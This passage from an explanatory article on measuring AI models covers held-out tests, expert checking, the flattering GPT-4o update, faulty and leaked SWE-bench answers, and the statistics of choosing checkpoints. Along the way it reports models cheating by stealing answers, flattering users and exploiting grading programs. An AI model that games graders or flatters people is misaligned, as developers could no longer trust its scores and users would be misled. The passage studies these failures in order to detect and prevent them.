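Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model may have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats stealing an answer as equivalent to working it out. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

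METR considers none of the three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Without records of how Sol reached its answers, METR would have had only the highest figure. A held-out test of an agent therefore needs such records as well as the final score.

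### Experts with time to check

Even a single comparison by untimed experts takes a lot of work. Suppose two versions of a policy are each right about half the time. Experts would need to check about 1,570 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 minutes per answer, as in the code reviews described earlier, that is about 1,300 hours for each version.

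A developer who suspects a particular hack can use a more sensitive measure. In the opening example, accuracy did not change, but labellers' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 28% to 60%. Detecting a change that large takes only about 34 wrong answers from each version. Half the answers are wrong, so experts would have to check about 68 per version to find that many, which would take 57 hours. Ordinary labellers would then judge the wrong ones.

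Experts can also be inconsistent. The maintainers, for example, accepted only 68% of the code that had already been merged. Checking more answers evens out this inconsistency, but it doesn't remove a bias that the experts share with the training labellers.

### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

The results people get when they use a model are the most relevant measure of its quality, and they can contradict a benchmark. METR notes that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers in an early-2025 trial, when leading models could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems.

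Users' approval is a weaker measure than the results of their work, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before launch:

- Its standard test sets generally gave good results, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. They failed the third condition.
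- In trials with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. These trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the training reward. If users approved of flattery, both would favour it, so the trials failed the second condition.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

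OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it, but later called the launch the wrong decision. Within about two days of the full release, the problem had become clear in use, and the company began to withdraw the update.

The testers' impressions came closest to meeting all three conditions, but they were vague and unquantified. The account omits how many testers had doubts and how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. Without the second figure, it is hard to know how much weight their warning deserved at the time. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good.

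### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A held-out measure can also be wrong from the start or become less accurate as models learn its answers. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, did not solve them consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem.

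The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it covered. In 35.5% of all audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. A further 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, but that is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

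METR's maintainers found far fewer valid patches among those that failed the tests. They reviewed 31 such patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The samples differed, and so did the standards, since code can work correctly and still not be good enough to merge.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes describing a setting that the tests required but the problem description omitted. Leaked answers can therefore raise a model's score on problems where faulty tests would otherwise lower it.

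OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

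Leaked answers can make a worthless reward look useful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that trained a Qwen mathematics model on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025. When other researchers gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, while a Llama model did so 3.8% of the time. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain comes from memorised problems, but anyone using only MATH-500 would have wrongly concluded that the random reward was useful.

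### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Even a sound, secret test wears out when a developer uses it repeatedly to make choices. Suppose a developer saves 50 checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from different points in training, and tests each on 300 prompts that it can pass or fail. Suppose also that every checkpoint has a true pass rate of 50%. The standard deviation of each score is then

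$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{300}} = 0.029$$

or 2.9 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent, normally distributed values lies 2.25 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best checkpoint therefore appears to beat the true rate by 2.25 × 2.9, or about 6.5 points, although it is no better than the others.

| Number of checkpoints | False gain with 300 prompts | False gain with 1,200 prompts |
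|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 500 | 8.8 points | 4.4 points |

Using four times as many prompts halves the false gain. The false gain is also smaller when the checkpoints tend to pass and fail the same prompts, as checkpoints from one training run often do, because shared noise shifts all their scores together. With 50 checkpoints and 300 prompts, a correlation of 0.75 between the noise in their scores reduces the false gain from 6.5 points to 3.2.

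The simplest safeguard is a final set of prompts that nobody has used to make decisions. The developer picks a checkpoint using the first set and tests only that one on the final set, where its expected score is the true 50%. With 300 prompts in the final set, the score still has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, but choosing the winner no longer inflates it. If the developer dislikes the result and tries another checkpoint on the same prompts, selection starts to inflate scores on the final set too.

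Another safeguard is to replace some of the prompts regularly, which also limits the damage from leaks. Testing one unchanged model on the old and new prompts shows whether the new ones are harder. The new prompts need their own audit, as SWE-bench Pro shows.

Developers can also limit access to the test prompts. A separate team can hold them, count how often anyone uses them and release only an overall score, so that nobody can tune the policy to particular questions. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published test sets and carefully filtering training data. It also favours having experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade them, despite the cost.

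None of these safeguards corrects a bias in the measure. If a held-out judge overrates long answers, choosing the best of 50 checkpoints by its scores will favour a long-winded one, and retesting on fresh prompts with the same judge will favour it again.

### Detecting a hack and preventing it

A held-out measure can miss a hack if only the average is reported, because an average can hide large changes. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend also reporting results for individual problems and categories. In one study they review, three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, while average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Gupta and Joshi also advise plotting a trusted measure of quality beside the reward throughout training, and measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's answers at the start and end.

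Detecting reward hacking doesn't prevent it unless the developer acts on the finding. GPT-4o's testers noticed that something was wrong with an update, but OpenAI released it anyway. An unwelcome result is harder to explain away if the developer sets a rule before training, such as stopping when expert-checked accuracy falls by a stated amount.

Stopping training or returning to an earlier checkpoint limits the damage, but the faulty reward remains, and the policy would learn the same hack in the next run. Preventing that requires changing the reward, the training data or what the policy can access. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, securing the programs that graded AI agents cut the share of attempts that exploited those programs from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed their tasks just as often.

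Adding the held-out measure to the reward can correct the known fault, but the policy can then learn to exploit the measure's own errors, and the developer can no longer use the measure to detect this. Using the measure to choose training data creates a similar problem. In another study in the review, researchers first trained six models to imitate example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Filtering the examples by true quality removed the inherited hacking, but a measure that has filtered the training data no longer meets the first condition, so the developer needs a different measure to judge the result.
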